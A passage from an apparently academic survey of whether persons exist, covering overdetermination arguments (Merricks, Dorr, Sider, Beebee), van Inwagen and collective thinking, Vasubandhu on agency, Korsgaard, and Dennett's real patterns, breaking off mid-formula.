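Merricks believes that we exist and are human organisms, made of atoms as baseballs would be if they existed. He therefore has to explain why we exist and baseballs do not, and his explanation is consciousness. He argues that we cause things by having conscious mental properties, and that the atoms do not settle whether anything has those properties.

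Merricks argues that the features of atoms and the relations among them do not fix whether they make up something conscious. He considers all of his atoms except those in his left index finger. These atoms do not now make up a conscious being, because then there would be two conscious beings in his chair. If he lost the finger and the other atoms stayed exactly as they were, they would make up a conscious being, namely Merricks. Neither the atoms themselves nor their relations to one another would have changed. Merricks also holds that being conscious is intrinsic, meaning that it depends on what a thing is like in itself and not on its surroundings. *Maximality and Consciousness* (2003) gives a version of the argument in which a conscious human being shrinks.

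If the atoms do not fix our conscious properties, our decisions can do something the atoms do not already do. When I decide to raise my hand, I cause my atoms to move, so I am relevant to what they cause, and step 2 is false of me. Merricks thinks the same is true of dogs and dolphins. He adds that people who believe in free will and think determinism would rule it out should welcome this view of the mind.

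### A parallel argument against people

Dorr (2002), in *Merricks on the existence of human organisms*, replaces "baseball" with "human organism" in the second step of Merricks's argument against baseballs. The new premise is that whenever an organism causes something, its atoms cause it too, and the organism is irrelevant to whether they do. The rest of the argument then leads to the conclusion that there are no human organisms. Merricks has to show that the new premise is less plausible than the old one.

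Dorr doubts that the case of the finger shows this. He defends Theodore Sider's proposal that a conscious being must have the right sort of internal organisation and must not be part of a larger thing that has it. On this proposal, the atoms outside the finger fail to make up a conscious being simply because they are part of a larger one. This resembles the earlier answer about droplets and clouds.

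Merricks thinks this has an unbelievable consequence either way. If life seems the same to the slightly smaller thing as it does to him, then his chair contains millions of beings who wrongly think they are conscious, and he can't be sure he isn't one of them. If the smaller thing has no inner life, then one atom in a finger can make the difference between having no inner life and having a human being's.

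This dilemma assumes that we can ask separately about the inner life of the smaller thing. A reductionist can reply that there is one stream of experience, which depends on one brain, and that the atom in the finger affects only which of two overlapping things we should credit with that experience. On this view, gaining or losing the atom neither adds a thinker nor starts or stops any experience.

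If the atoms do not determine which conscious beings exist, as Merricks concludes, there could be a world exactly like ours, atom for atom, in which the conscious being in Merricks's chair does not include his left index finger. Dorr cannot make sense of this. Merricks accepts that it is possible but says we know it isn't actual, just as we know that the world did not begin five minutes ago.

Dorr's most important objection would stand even if Merricks were right about consciousness. Physicists have explained a wide variety of events in terms of the smallest things, and in such theories earlier events among those things determine later ones, or at least their probabilities. Most of the evidence comes from outside living bodies, but physicists also apply laboratory results to the surface of the Sun and the inside of a coffee cup. No evidence suggests that atoms behave differently in conscious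 beings. So atoms are probably enough to cause whatever a person causes, whether or not they determine what the person is thinking. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim used a similar premise to argue against mental properties distinct from physical ones.

Merricks answers by imagining ghosts that often move atoms and whose actions are independent of the atoms. It would be an astonishing coincidence if every movement they caused also had a sufficient physical cause. So anyone who believed in these ghosts should deny that atoms' movements always have sufficient physical causes, and Merricks thinks the same reasoning applies to conscious beings.

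But the inference works equally well in the other direction. If atoms in brains behave like atoms elsewhere, that is evidence that nothing in the brain resembles these ghosts. Merricks would need the case of the missing finger to outweigh the evidence from physics, which is doubtful. Someone who trusts the physics more, and still accepts his rule against overdetermination, will conclude that there are no people either.

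Dorr also asks about things people do without thinking. When a 75 kg person stands on scales, her atoms together weigh 75 kg and cause the reading. If her own weight causes it too, the reading is overdetermined after all. If her weight and shape cause nothing, it seems nobody can see her, because we see things by their shapes and colours.

Merricks accepts that people's weights and shapes cause nothing. If you throw him through a window, his atoms break it, and he breaks it only indirectly, through his mind's effects on where those atoms are. He thinks he is visible because he causes his atoms to give other people the right visual experiences, for instance by raising his hand. This account works better for someone who is waving than for someone who has been unconscious for a week, because her mind has had little to do with how she now looks.

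### Whether a whole and its parts are one cause too many

These arguments depend on the rule against overdetermination, and Sider (2003), in *What's So Bad about Overdetermination*, asks what justifies it. No accepted theory of causation implies that one cause uses up the available causing and leaves none for a second, as though causation were a fluid. For instance, many philosophers think that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. On that view, the ball and its atoms both cause the window to break, because the window would have survived if either had not existed.

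It is no coincidence that a ball arrives together with its atoms. Sider thinks that such atoms necessarily make up a ball, so we could not have one without the other. By contrast, it would be a series of coincidences if every shooting involved two independent gunmen.

Merricks might object that Sider assumes the point at issue, since an eliminativist denies that the atoms make up anything. But Sider doesn't need to prove that they do, because he is answering the complaint that believing in baseballs means accepting a mass of coincidences. If baseballs exist, there are no such coincidences to accept.

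Beebee (2017), in *Ontology and Overdetermination*, develops this answer using a glove made of a leather shell, a lining and some thread. If these parts keep a hand warm and make up a glove, then the glove keeps the hand warm, and we don't need to look for a second source of warmth. By contrast, if a vampire is found with a stake through his heart, we would need to find something like a silver bullet to conclude that a gun also killed him, because a shot would be a separate process. The glove and its parts involve only one process, and Beebee concludes that a glove can be a genuine cause even though its parts already suffice for everything it does.

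She also gives an example against the principle that we have no ordinary reason to believe in something if all its known effects would have happened without it. Two wizards, Merlin and Morgana, have sworn to turn princes into frogs only when both cast the spell at once. Each spell requires a new wand, carved with the wizard's name and the date. A reliable witness sees Merlin cast the spell on 1 April, and a prince becomes a frog. We then have good reason to believe that a wand marked "Morgana, 1 April" exists, although Merlin's spell was enough by itself to transform the prince.

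Beebee admits that the case is far-fetched, but one exception is enough to refute the principle. The case does less to show that gloves exist. We believe in Morgana's wand because we know about the pact. The corresponding fact about the glove would be that leather, lining and thread make up a further thing, which Merricks denies.

Árnadóttir, in *Overdetermination and Elimination*, grants that atoms arranged baseballwise are enough to break the window, but denies that this makes the baseball redundant. She argues that to infer that it does, one must assume that a second sufficient cause would bring additional causal powers. That assumption is reasonable for separate causes, such as two bullets. But if the ball consists of the atoms, we should expect it to add nothing to what they can do on a particular occasion, so its failure to add anything is no evidence against its existence.

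Árnadóttir draws a comparison with David Lewis's argument about a plastic dishpan. Lewis asked why, if the pan and the plastic are two things, they don't weigh twice as much together. They would weigh twice as much if they were separate, but they share all their matter. In her terms, distinct things need only be non-identical, while separate things must also consist of different matter.

The Personalists could use the same distinction against Vasubandhu. A person who can outlast any particular set of aggregates is distinct from them, but need not be separate from them as a soul would be. But such a person has no powers beyond those of the aggregates at the time, which is less than the Personalists wanted and close to what reductionists believe.

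Árnadóttir also mentions that the atoms might not do everything the ball does, because they might give the ball its powers without having those powers themselves. She doesn't rely on this, and is inclined to think that the atoms do have them. But she finds it coherent to suppose that some atoms have certain powers precisely because they make up a certain sort of object. If so, the person might matter even to an account of what the atoms can do. This would suit the Personalists' view of murder, but she hasn't argued that it is true.

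She also does not accept that we gain much by denying that the ball exists. Once we say that atoms are arranged tablewise, with everything we normally attribute to a table, it is hard to see what else a table would require. She imagines a dieter who declines a slice of cake but accepts "some cake particles arranged slice-wise" instead.

### What redundancy can establish

To Sider, one complaint about overdetermination seems reasonable, that it is gratuitous to believe in a second cause when the first already explains the effect. But he points out that this undermines only one argument for baseballs, that something must cause our experiences of them, and few philosophers have ever relied on that argument. Someone may have other reasons to believe in baseballs, and the complaint does not show that the belief is false. Orensanz (2023), in *Overdetermination and the Epistemic Argument*, likewise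 separates Merricks's argument that there are no baseballs from his argument that we should suspend belief in them.

In his *Replies*, Merricks says only that a theory without systematic overdetermination is better if everything else is equal. Whether everything else is equal depends on each theory's other merits, such as how well it deals with vagueness and how many ordinary beliefs it implies are false.

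Redundancy is also a poor guide to which wholes exist. Beebee imagines that she and Merricks carry a couch together, and asks whether there is a two-headed beast, composed of them, that carries it. If the beast existed, it would be as redundant as a glove and as genuine a cause. A rule against redundant causes would therefore exclude gloves as well as the beast, so if we want to keep gloves, we need some other reason to reject the beast. Beebee tentatively suggests that gloves and tigers are stable and hold together, so we can make useful generalisations about them, whereas the beast would last only until the couch was in place.

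There is a further difficulty with people, because our reasons for believing in ourselves may not depend on our effects. I believe in a baseball because of what I see and feel, but I don't infer my own existence from broken windows or readings on scales. Merricks says he can "somehow just tell" that he exists. An eliminativist can answer that atoms arranged personwise would produce the same conviction, but must then explain how there can be a conviction when nobody is convinced. The fact that the atoms suffice to break a window doesn't help explain this.

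## Whether thinking and choosing require someone who does them

In the seventeenth century René Descartes looked for a belief he could not doubt. He could doubt that he had a body, since he might be dreaming, but not that he existed, because doubting is a way of thinking and he had to exist to think. If "I think, therefore I exist" is a good argument, there is at least one thinker, and anyone who thinks, including an eliminativist, seems to be a counterexample to eliminativism.

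Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, an eighteenth-century German physicist known for his aphorisms, doubted that Descartes was entitled to the "I" in "I think". We say "it is raining" without supposing that anything does the raining. Lichtenberg suggested saying "it thinks" in the same way, so that a thought would be an event that belongs to no one.

Suppose Ruth thinks, "My dentist's appointment is at nine and the buses are late." Lichtenberg could report that there is a thought to this effect. The British philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out that if there is a thought that the appointment is at nine and a thought that the buses are late, it doesn't follow that there is a thought that both are true, because the dentist may be thinking one and a bus driver the other. We have to group thoughts before we can say that two of them combine into a third, or that one contradicts another. We can group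 them by saying that Ruth thinks them, but not by saying only that there is thinking.

A follower of Lichtenberg could group thoughts by the brain they occur in, and say that the thought that both things are true occurs in the brain on this pillow. But a brain consists of many things. Can they do Ruth's thinking without making up one thinker?

### Shelves and thinkers

Peter van Inwagen argues in *Material Beings* (1990) that thinking and choosing cannot happen without someone who does them. He denies that shelves exist. A shelf seems to hold up books, but we can describe the same facts by saying that many particles, arranged shelfwise, cling together and push up on the books, each supplying a little of the force. Because the particles do this together, we don't need to suppose that there is also a shelf. Atakan (2025), in *I Do Not Exist, Never Existed, and Shall Never Exist*, applies the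 same method to "There are two cars in front of me", which becomes the claim that some things arranged carwise are in front of me, and so are some other things arranged carwise.

According to van Inwagen, particles cannot cooperate in this way to feel a pain or plan for tomorrow; they must make up one thing that feels or plans. Thinking certainly occurs, and presumably no single particle does it, so at least one thing with parts exists. Atakan quotes a shorter version of the argument against mereological nihilism: I exist and am not a partless thing, so at least one thing with parts exists and nihilism is false.

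Van Inwagen then has to explain why some particles make up a thinker while others do not make up a shelf. He answers that several things make up a further thing only if their activity constitutes a life. A life is an event, and we can usually tell whether the life we see now is the one we saw earlier. It also keeps itself going, unlike the jet of a fountain, which needs a pump. The same particles cannot constitute two lives at once, although the same twenty people can be both a choir and a football club. On this account Ruth exists, and so do oaks and bacteria, but her bed does not.

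The premise "I think" does not fully support van Inwagen's conclusion. Oaks don't think, so the case for oaks depends on his general rule about lives. It is also not obvious that a thinking thing has to be alive. If something with parts could think without being alive, either its particles would make up a thinker without constituting a life, or they would cooperate in thinking. In both cases, van Inwagen would have to give up part of his view. Merricks also accepts that people exist and denies that furniture does, but his argument relies on the causal powers of consciousness, so it does not commit him to the existence of oaks.

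### Whether many things can think one thought

In *Personal identity, reductionism and eliminativism*, Gould (2010) starts from materialism and argues that atoms arranged personwise can think and can have any belief, hope or other attitude that a person could have. Gould notes that many arguments for making an exception of persons depend on the idea that thinking needs a single, unified subject.

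People can do many things only as a group. Twelve police officers can surround a house even though no single officer surrounds it, and we don't have to believe in a thirteenth thing, the cordon, to explain this. If thinking is like surrounding, then "Ruth thinks that the buses are late" is true because of what many atoms do together, and the singular noun "Ruth" is no evidence of a single thinker.

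A thought experiment by the psychologist William James seems to count against this. In 1890 he imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a twelve-word sentence. However hard each man concentrates on his word, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence. Likewise, if we gave the ten words of Ruth's thought to ten people, none of them would realise that she is going to miss her appointment.

This counts against the idea that each atom thinks a small piece of the thought, but Gould doesn't need that idea. Officers can surround a house together without each surrounding a small piece of it. James's men also have nothing to do with one another, whereas brain cells constantly affect one another. If our ten people compare notes, they can work out that Ruth needs a taxi, which none of them could have worked out alone. So several things can jointly draw a conclusion, though we may still doubt that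 there is anything it is like for the ten people together to draw it.

Pruss (2020), in *Eliminativist relational dualism*, describes a view on which thinking doesn't require someone who does it. He had not found it in the literature, and he doesn't recommend it, since he treats his own existence as far more probable than Unger's other premises. On this view, no particle has mental properties and there are no wholes to have them. Instead, the particles arranged as Pruss at his keyboard were collectively aware of the smoothness of the space bar. Awareness is a nonphysical relation among particles, with no fixed number of places. Unlike "taller than", which always relates two things, it may hold among 10²⁸ particles now and slightly more or fewer a moment later, as particles come and go.

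One advantage of the collective view is that only the mind needs explaining. Dualists who attribute mental properties to a whole human being must also explain why many particles make up one thing. Pruss thinks the collective view can also account for the unity of experience. On his account, Ruth hears the rain and feels the warmth of the blanket in a single experience because her particles jointly possess one conscious property.

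Joint possession alone does not unify experiences. The same villagers can jointly own a field and jointly fill a church, though the two are unconnected. A unified experience also requires Ruth's particles to stand in one relation to the rain and the warmth taken together, and the view does not explain why they should. But an undivided thinker would not explain this either. Ruth heard the radio yesterday and feels the blanket now, and although (we suppose) the same thinker had both experiences, they are not parts of one experience. So having one owner cannot be what unifies experiences, and their unity is weaker evidence for a single thinker than it first seems.

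Nihilists have a more technical reason to be wary of the collective view. Sider (2013), in *Against Parthood*, defends nihilism with the example of three particles in a triangle. Everyone agrees about their charges, masses and positions, and the only dispute is whether there is also a fourth thing composed of the three. Denying it, he says, is no more absurd than denying that there are smirks in addition to smirking faces. But he concedes that nihilism would face a challenge if some basic properties of wholes could not be turned into relations among particles, and he suggests this might happen if the relations had no fixed number of places. Pruss's relations have no fixed number of places. Sider doubts that there are such properties, and materialists can agree with him, but they then have to explain Ruth's experience in terms of physical relations alone.

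It is also unclear which particles do the thinking. Pruss's figure of 10²⁸ could be off by a factor of ten, depending on whether we count the brain or the whole body. If every slightly different collection of particles in Ruth's head is aware of the rain, her head contains billions of experiencers, which is the result that made Unger change his mind. A dualist could posit a law that picks out one collection, but a materialist may have to say that there is one process of thinking and no fact about exactly which atoms take part.

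The particles involved in a deliberation also change over time. Ruth breathes out something like 5 × 10²⁰ molecules of carbon dioxide in a single breath, so if she lies there for ten minutes, the particles present when her question is answered are not exactly the ones present when it was raised. Van Inwagen can say that a single organism raised the question and answered it. The eliminativist can compare Ruth's deliberation to a conversation that continues around a dinner table while guests come and go. The comparison is reasonable, but it makes the deliberation depend on how successive states connect, and no longer on any group of thinkers that lasts from beginning to end.

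Atakan adds that van Inwagen's short argument is circular, because "I exist" refutes nihilism only if "I" stands for one composite thing, which nihilists deny. Atakan also rewrites "I believe that there is a car" without a believer: some of the particles arranged as Atakan are arranged so that they give rise to beliefwise electrochemical activity, which is about particles arranged carwise. This takes for granted that electrochemical activity can be about something, which is much of what we wanted to understand. The charge of circularity is partly fair. Someone may be more certain of existing than of any argument for nihilism, and so may reasonably use "I exist" as a premise. But although it is hard to doubt that something or other is thinking, van Inwagen needs it to be one thing.

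### Who asserts that nobody exists?

If Ruth shouts "There's nobody at home!" down the stairs, her shouting it is enough to make it false, though it was true yesterday, when the house was empty. Eliminativists are accused of refuting themselves in a similar way. "There are no persons" is not a contradiction, and it was true before there were any human beings or other persons. But if only persons can assert things, anyone who asserts it says something false.

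An eliminativist who accepts collective thinking can answer that atoms arranged personwise make the assertion. Unger could not give this answer in 1979, because he applied the sorites argument to "entity with a capacity for thought" as well as to "person". He concluded that nobody can understand or accept his argument. If we therefore accept that thinkers exist, the argument eliminates them again, and the reasoning repeats.

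Unger defends himself with the imaginary society in which children learn explicit, inconsistent rules for words such as "person". A critic there points out that the rules contradict each other, and conservative philosophers reply that if the critic were right, nobody could understand him. Unger thinks this is a poor defence, because the rules, which every child can recite, would still be inconsistent. Anyone who criticises a whole language has to use its words and so ends up in a paradox, and he thinks the same is true of us.

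Unger is right that pointing to the paradox would not make inconsistent rules consistent. But it matters how sure we are that we have those rules. Someone shown a proof that 1 = 2 looks for the step that divides by zero rather than concluding that arithmetic is inconsistent. Unger's conclusion implies that nobody has ever had a reason to accept his premises, which is a good reason to recheck them. There are several ways to deny the premise that one cell never makes a difference.

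Unger himself raised a difficulty that may be worse. He wanted to replace inconsistent words with consistent ones, and the replacement for "person" should suit its users' interests. But he asked whose interests these could be if there are no people. Choosing the new word would need "an impossible bootstrap operation", and he could not think of a harder problem in any field. An eliminativist therefore needs to explain choosing as well as thinking.

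In *Persons, Virtual Persons, and Radical Interpretation*, Bourke (2015) makes a similar objection, based on language, to Dennett's account of the self. Talking to one another involves understanding, and Bourke finds it hard to imagine how understanding, as opposed to the transmission of data, could occur if language users were not subjects. He grants that one might provisionally treat the self as hypothetical while investigating it. His point counts against anyone who denies that there is any understanding, but it is less clear that it counts against Gould, who holds that many atoms jointly understand.

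### Getting out of bed without an agent

When Ruth gets up, most people would say the action happened because she performed it. Vasubandhu, replying to a non-Buddhist opponent who believed in a lasting self, denied that an action needs such an agent. According to him, memory gives rise to desire, desire to deliberation, and deliberation to effort. Effort then stirs an inner wind, which in ancient Indian physiology moves the limbs. In Ruth's case, a memory of last year's toothache produces a wish not to have another. This leads her to compare the bus with walking, then to an effort, and her feet reach the floor.

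Each step causes the next, and nothing else has to intervene. Vasubandhu compared the self to the chants a quack doctor utters over his patients while the herbs cure them.

Hanner (2018), in *Moral Agency and the Paradox of Self-Interested Concern for the Future*, explains that Vasubandhu's opponent requires an agent to perform the action, own it, and have a power to act that doesn't depend on anything else. Vasubandhu accepts the first two requirements but reinterprets them, so that the agent is simply the chief cause of the action. To show that a cause can also be an owner, he asks what it means for Caitra to own a cow. The opponent answers that Caitra can use the cow as he wishes. Ownership is therefore a kind of control, and since a cause controls its effect, it can count as the effect's owner. Vasubandhu rejects the third requirement because nothing acts independently of other factors.

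The word "chief" matters because Vasubandhu's text also counts as a cause anything that could have prevented an event and did not. An objector asks why, in that case, all sentient beings are not guilty of every murder. Vasubandhu replies that only the chief cause is the agent. Similarly, the bus company didn't stop Ruth from getting up, but it isn't the agent of her getting up.

It is harder to say which link in her own chain is the agent. If it is the effort, the agent is gone almost at once and is not the one that remembered the toothache. Hanner thinks that the opponent wanted an owner who keeps many memories over time, so the argument about the cow seems at first to change the subject. To repair it, he suggests that we give the name "Ruth" to a whole stream of aggregates. Since the chief cause belongs to this stream, we may say that Ruth acted. Vasubandhu similarly explains that when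 we say a man called Devadatta is walking, his stream of aggregates is arising in one place after another.

Hanner connects the theory with what Western philosophers call the problem of the disappearing agent. If an account of action mentions only events that cause other events, our actions seem to become things that happen to us. Ruth would be only the place where a decision occurred. But this assumes that she is something separate from the memory, the wish and the effort, and that they happen to her. A reductionist says she consists of such things, and an eliminativist says there is nobody for them to happen to. Both can still distinguish getting up from falling out of bed asleep, which involves no deliberation.

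The distinction needs care, because a wish can cause the movement that would satisfy it without any action taking place. The American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope, and who knows that he could do it by loosening his hold. The thought unnerves him so much that his hand slips. The wish caused the fall, but he did not drop the man on purpose. Vasubandhu's chain must therefore run in the right way, and it is hard to say exactly what that is. Adding an agent doesn't solve this, since we would still have to say when the agent moved the hand and when the hand just slipped.

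### Whether being an agent feels like anything

Ruth may object that she felt herself getting up. If people have a special experience of authoring their actions, Buddhists who deny that agents exist have to explain it. Chadha, who reads Vasubandhu as an eliminativist about persons, argues that there is no such experience.

The philosopher Tim Bayne supports the opposite view with the reports of patients who say that one of their hands acts by itself, or that someone else puts thoughts into their heads. He takes these reports as some evidence that healthy people have an experience of agency, which has gone wrong in these patients. Chadha replies that they show only that there is a vivid experience of *not* being the author. Ruth can treat her actions as her own by default unless something feels alien, just as people judge that they acted freely because nobody forced them, without consulting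 a feeling of freedom. Chadha notes that even philosophers who believe in the experience of agency call it thin and hard to notice.

The default explanation is plausible for authorship, and if it is right, Buddhists have one less thing to explain. But Chadha sets aside beliefs and judgments about agency, and Ruth still judges by default that *she* got up. Her hesitation over the weather also felt like something, whether or not authorship does. So even if Chadha is right about the feeling of authorship, we still need to ask why Ruth thinks of herself as one agent, and whether she could decide anything if she stopped thinking of herself that way.

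### Acting for one's own future

Hanner thinks that ordinary moral agents, on Vasubandhu's account, cannot stop thinking in terms of "I". The opponent asks why anyone would act for the future if there is no self, and Vasubandhu answers that people act with the thought "so that I shall be happy and not suffer". When the opponent asks what "I" refers to, Vasubandhu says it refers to the aggregates, and that we know this because the aggregates are what people are attached to. Hanner points out that this explains why Ruth goes to the dentist, but not whether she has a good reason to go.

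A similar gap appears when the opponent asks why a person has a sense of "I" about one body and not others. Vasubandhu says this sense is causally related only to the person's own stream and comes from a mental habit that has no beginning and involves ignorance. An observer can easily tell Caitra from his cow, because they are two streams. But Ruth also has to tell *herself* from the dentist, and Hanner argues that Vasubandhu can explain this only by appealing to the mistaken sense of individuality he wants people to lose.

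Hanner thinks this leads to a paradox. To reach liberation, people have to give up attachment and the sense of being a lasting individual. But to set out on the path, they have to care about their own future happiness, which seems to require both.

He finds two parts of an answer elsewhere in Vasubandhu's work. Vasubandhu separates harmful attachment from a wholesome wish for the end of suffering, which does not grow into possessiveness and need not be given up. He also classes the belief in a lasting self as morally neutral, because it is compatible with generosity. Someone may give to others because they think "I shall be happy in the next life". The belief is mistaken, but it can start people on a path that eventually cures them of it. Hanner (2016), in *Moral Agency under the No-Self Premise*, accordingly reads Vasubandhu as a reductionist for whom a conventional, lasting self is essential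 to motives and actions. Chadha, by contrast, thinks that rebuilding a self or a sense of agency goes against the spirit of Buddhism.

Hanner's argument is about what people must believe, and a necessary belief can be false. A tired swimmer may reach the shore only because she thinks it is closer than it is. The belief is probably not necessary for everyone, either. Buddhists hold that an *arhat*, someone who has reached liberation, has no delusion of self and still acts. Even unenlightened people save money for grandchildren, so caring about a future life doesn't always require thinking that it will be one's own. Ruth could look after the tooth for the sake of whoever will be using it next year. She might find this a weaker motive on a wet morning, and this is where Hanner is most clearly right.

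### One body and one decision

In a 1989 reply to Parfit, the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard defended the more demanding claim that people have to regard themselves as single agents for practical reasons, even if Parfit is right that no deep fact unites a person. Ruth wants to stay warm and to save her tooth. She has only one body, which cannot both stay and go, so she has to settle the conflict.

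Korsgaard also wrote that when you deliberate, it seems from the inside as if there were something over and above your desires that is you and that chooses which desire to act on. Ruth looks for a reason instead of waiting to see which desire is stronger, and when she acts on it, she treats the decision as her own. Most of what people value also takes time. The body that leaves the bed at eight has to sit in the dentist's chair at nine, and careers and friendships last for decades, so Ruth can't pursue them without identifying with whoever will have her body later. Parfit compared persons to nations, but Korsgaard preferred to compare them to states, which can act because they have a constitution and procedures for reaching decisions.

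Having one body requires less unity than it may seem to. Ruth can hum while she dresses and worry while she hums, and her motives conflict only when they would move her body in incompatible ways. Even then, the need for a joint decision doesn't show that there is only one decider, since two people in a canoe also have to agree on which bank to steer for.

Still, Korsgaard has found a difference between persons and chariots. Wheels and an axle can roll without regarding themselves as a chariot, but Ruth can't weigh her reasons without treating herself as the one who will act on them. If "person" is only a convenient label, the thing it labels has to apply it to itself in order to function. An eliminativist can accept this and say that the atoms arranged as Ruth act together partly by producing the thought "I". A reductionist will answer that something organised in this way already is an agent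 and lacks nothing a real one would have.

### What "I" guarantees

Ruth cannot be mistaken in thinking that thinking is going on. Pruss's cautious version of Descartes's argument also concludes that there are "one or more things that individually or jointly engage in thought". She would need another argument to show that there is only one such thing, and the word "I" doesn't provide it. "I" refers to whoever is using it, so if many atoms are using it jointly, it refers to them, as "we" refers to a crew when they send a radio message.

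People can easily presuppose a single thinker without noticing. In *Against Materialism*, Plantinga argues that he could exist when no part of his body does, so he is not his body or any part of it. This argument assumes that "I" refers to one thing. Someone who thinks it refers to many atoms would see no reason to agree that Plantinga could still exist once those atoms were gone.

The first-person standpoint gives Ruth even less assurance that she persists through time. By the time she gets to "the buses are late", the first half of her sentence is over, and she has to rely on memory to know that she thought it. A false memory might seem just the same. She can very safely predict that she will still exist at nine, but she bases that prediction on what she knows about human beings, not on introspection.

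To choose whether to get up, Ruth also has to treat the matter as open and as hers to settle. If she only predicts whether she will, as her sister might, she isn't deciding. But having to treat the matter this way doesn't show that it is open, or that there is one thing that makes the decision. A chess player thinking about the next move has to treat the game as undecided, even if the position is already lost.

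## Compression as a test of what is real

Eliminativists hold that "person" is only a convenient word, but we can still ask why it is convenient. People predict one another fairly well by thinking in terms of persons, whereas nobody would gain anything from a word for the Moon together with their left shoe. Perhaps only some abstractions follow the structure of the world. If we could test for this, we might find that some are useful because they are real.

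### Centres of gravity

A chair that someone tips back will fall once its centre of gravity is no longer above its base. In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, the philosopher Dennett points out how strange a centre of gravity is. It has a location but no mass or colour, and it can jump from one place to another without crossing the space between, as when someone sticks bubble gum on the handle of a jug. It is neither one of the chair's atoms nor a further thing beside them. Dennett calls it a theorist's fiction, but not as a criticism, because it has a well-defined role in physics.

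Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, quotes one critic who took centres of gravity to be useful falsehoods and another who took them to be real. He responds with the "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. If mathematical points exist, this one exists as surely as the Earth's centre of gravity, but it is useless. Dennett was less interested in whether abstract objects exist than in what makes some of them worth using.

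He thinks that a self is an abstraction too. By "self" he means the main character of the story that a human being tells about their own life, or the story's "center of narrative gravity". He doesn't mean a whole human being, whose existence he doesn't question, or an inner owner of experiences, which he thinks nobody has.

This seems to require a real self to write the story, as Ishmael required Melville. Dennett replies by imagining a computer that writes novels, although it isn't conscious and its designers had no particular story in mind. Its novel begins "Call me Gilbert." He then puts the computer on wheels and gives it a television eye. If you hit it with a baseball bat, Gilbert soon gets hit in the story by somebody who looks like you. If you lock it in a closet, it calls for help. The hero's adventures now match the machine's, though no self invented him. Dennett suggests that human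 brains produce selves in much the same way.

Lynne Rudder Baker criticised the view that the self is a fiction. In reply, Dennett (2016), in *Artifactual selves*, distinguishes a theorist's fiction from an illusion. He compares the self to dollars, poems and software, which are not made of any material but depend on material things. He also compares it to the Equator. Sailors who cross the Equator are not under an illusion, even though there is no line in the water.

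The comparison with the Equator is a little too favourable, because drawing the Equator attributes nothing to the Earth that it lacks. Dennett says we arrive at the self by postulating a single central source of meaning, intention and understanding, but he doesn't believe the brain contains one. Someone who takes the postulate literally has a false belief, even if the abstraction is harmless when properly understood.

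### Who the story is about

In *Why Narratives Can't Create Selves*, Hiller grants that there are no selves apart from stories and argues that stories can't create them. He imagines a novel about Eve, who grows up on a farm, studies in a city and travels abroad. Halfway through, the reader learns that "Eve" was the name of two different women, one of whom spent most of her life on the farm and the other in the city. The sentences in the first half did not settle how many women there were, which depended on what the author intended or what readers assumed.

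Even if the author intends a single character, a story leaves out most of that character's mental life. Readers fill the gaps by assuming characters are like real people, which is why Sherlock Holmes has two nostrils although Conan Doyle never says so. But if real people lack the unity that a self requires, readers should assume the heroes of life stories lack it too. We could stipulate that the hero is unified, but Hiller says we might then as well stipulate that we are unified ourselves and leave out the story.

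The case of Gilbert suggests a partial answer. We know who his story is about because it keeps matching what happens to one machine. Similarly, a human life story has one hero largely because one body lived through the episodes, so the hero's unity comes mainly from the body rather than the story.

Sebo objects in *The Self as a Center of Psychological Gravity* that the hero of a life story often explains nothing. He borrows an example from the philosopher Marya Schechtman, in which a man forgets how often he was mean to his siblings and sincerely thinks of himself as a loving brother. It would be absurd to say that he punched his brother because the hero of his story is loving. An ordinary centre of gravity doesn't depend on belief in this way, since nobody can raise theirs by sincerely believing that their head weighs 100 pounds.

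Sebo proposes that a self is a simple set of beliefs, desires and habits at the centre of the changing ones a human being actually has. Suppose you think it 60 percent likely that God exists when you are with religious friends and 40 percent likely when you are with atheists, and you spend equal time with each. The centre is 50 percent, even if you never hold exactly that belief. Like a centre of gravity, it is there whether or not you have any opinion about it.

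So Sebo avoids Hiller's objection, since he doesn't claim that a story creates anything. But he leaves open whether the centre is real or a useful fiction, because he thinks this depends on how strict we are about what exists. The lost sock centre also doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of it, so we need another way to tell good abstractions from pointless ones.

### Bar codes and gliders

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett asks whether people really have beliefs. He starts with a simpler case, a picture of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. In each row, ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, so the picture shows five black squares. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. Describing the rule takes far fewer, and if a printer gets some dots wrong, one can send the rule with a list of exceptions.

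Dennett borrows a definition from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who calls a series random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself. So for Dennett, data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a dot-by-dot description, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

This last condition matters if, say, a quarter of the dots are wrong. Identifying one dot by its number takes about 10 bits, so listing the 225 exceptions would take over 2,000 bits, more than the 900 needed to send the picture dot by dot. But an efficient code can convey the same exceptions in about 730 bits. The pattern is therefore still there, although someone who knew only how to list exceptions would think it had gone.

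The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, extends the idea to things that seem to move. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each on or off. At every step, a cell is on if exactly three of its eight neighbours were on, stays as it was if exactly two were, and is off otherwise. The cells never move, but one arrangement of five "on" cells, the "glider", returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Other arrangements, called eaters, destroy gliders that run into them.

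On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, specifying one cell takes about 20 bits, so listing the five that make up a glider takes about 100. Once we have defined "glider", we need only about 24 bits to give its position and which of sixteen forms it has (four stages of its cycle in each of four directions). Prediction also becomes easier, because we know that a glider with a clear path moves 100 cells along its diagonal in 400 steps. Working this out by applying the rule to every cell at each step, even on a 200 by 200 grid, would take 16 million applications.

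You could in principle build a chess-playing computer out of gliders and eaters, on a Game of Life grid of about ten trillion cells. Anyone who recognised it as a chess computer could predict much of its future by working out a good chess move. Dennett thinks we predict each other in the same way. If you throw a brick at someone, you can predict that they will duck, but you could never work that out by tracing the light from the brick to their eyes and the chemistry from their eyes to their muscles.

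Still, the shortest complete description of a whole run of the game may be just the starting grid and Conway's rule, with no mention of gliders. The shortest complete history of the universe might likewise leave out people. Gliders and people are useful for describing the grid or the world at one moment, or for predicting one thing without calculating everything else. Both benefits are real, but the second saves time and effort, which matters only to someone whose time and effort are limited.

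### Counting the bits

No program can calculate Chaitin's measure for every string of digits. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, therefore uses a more practical quantity, total description length:

TDL(M) = L(M) + L(D | M)

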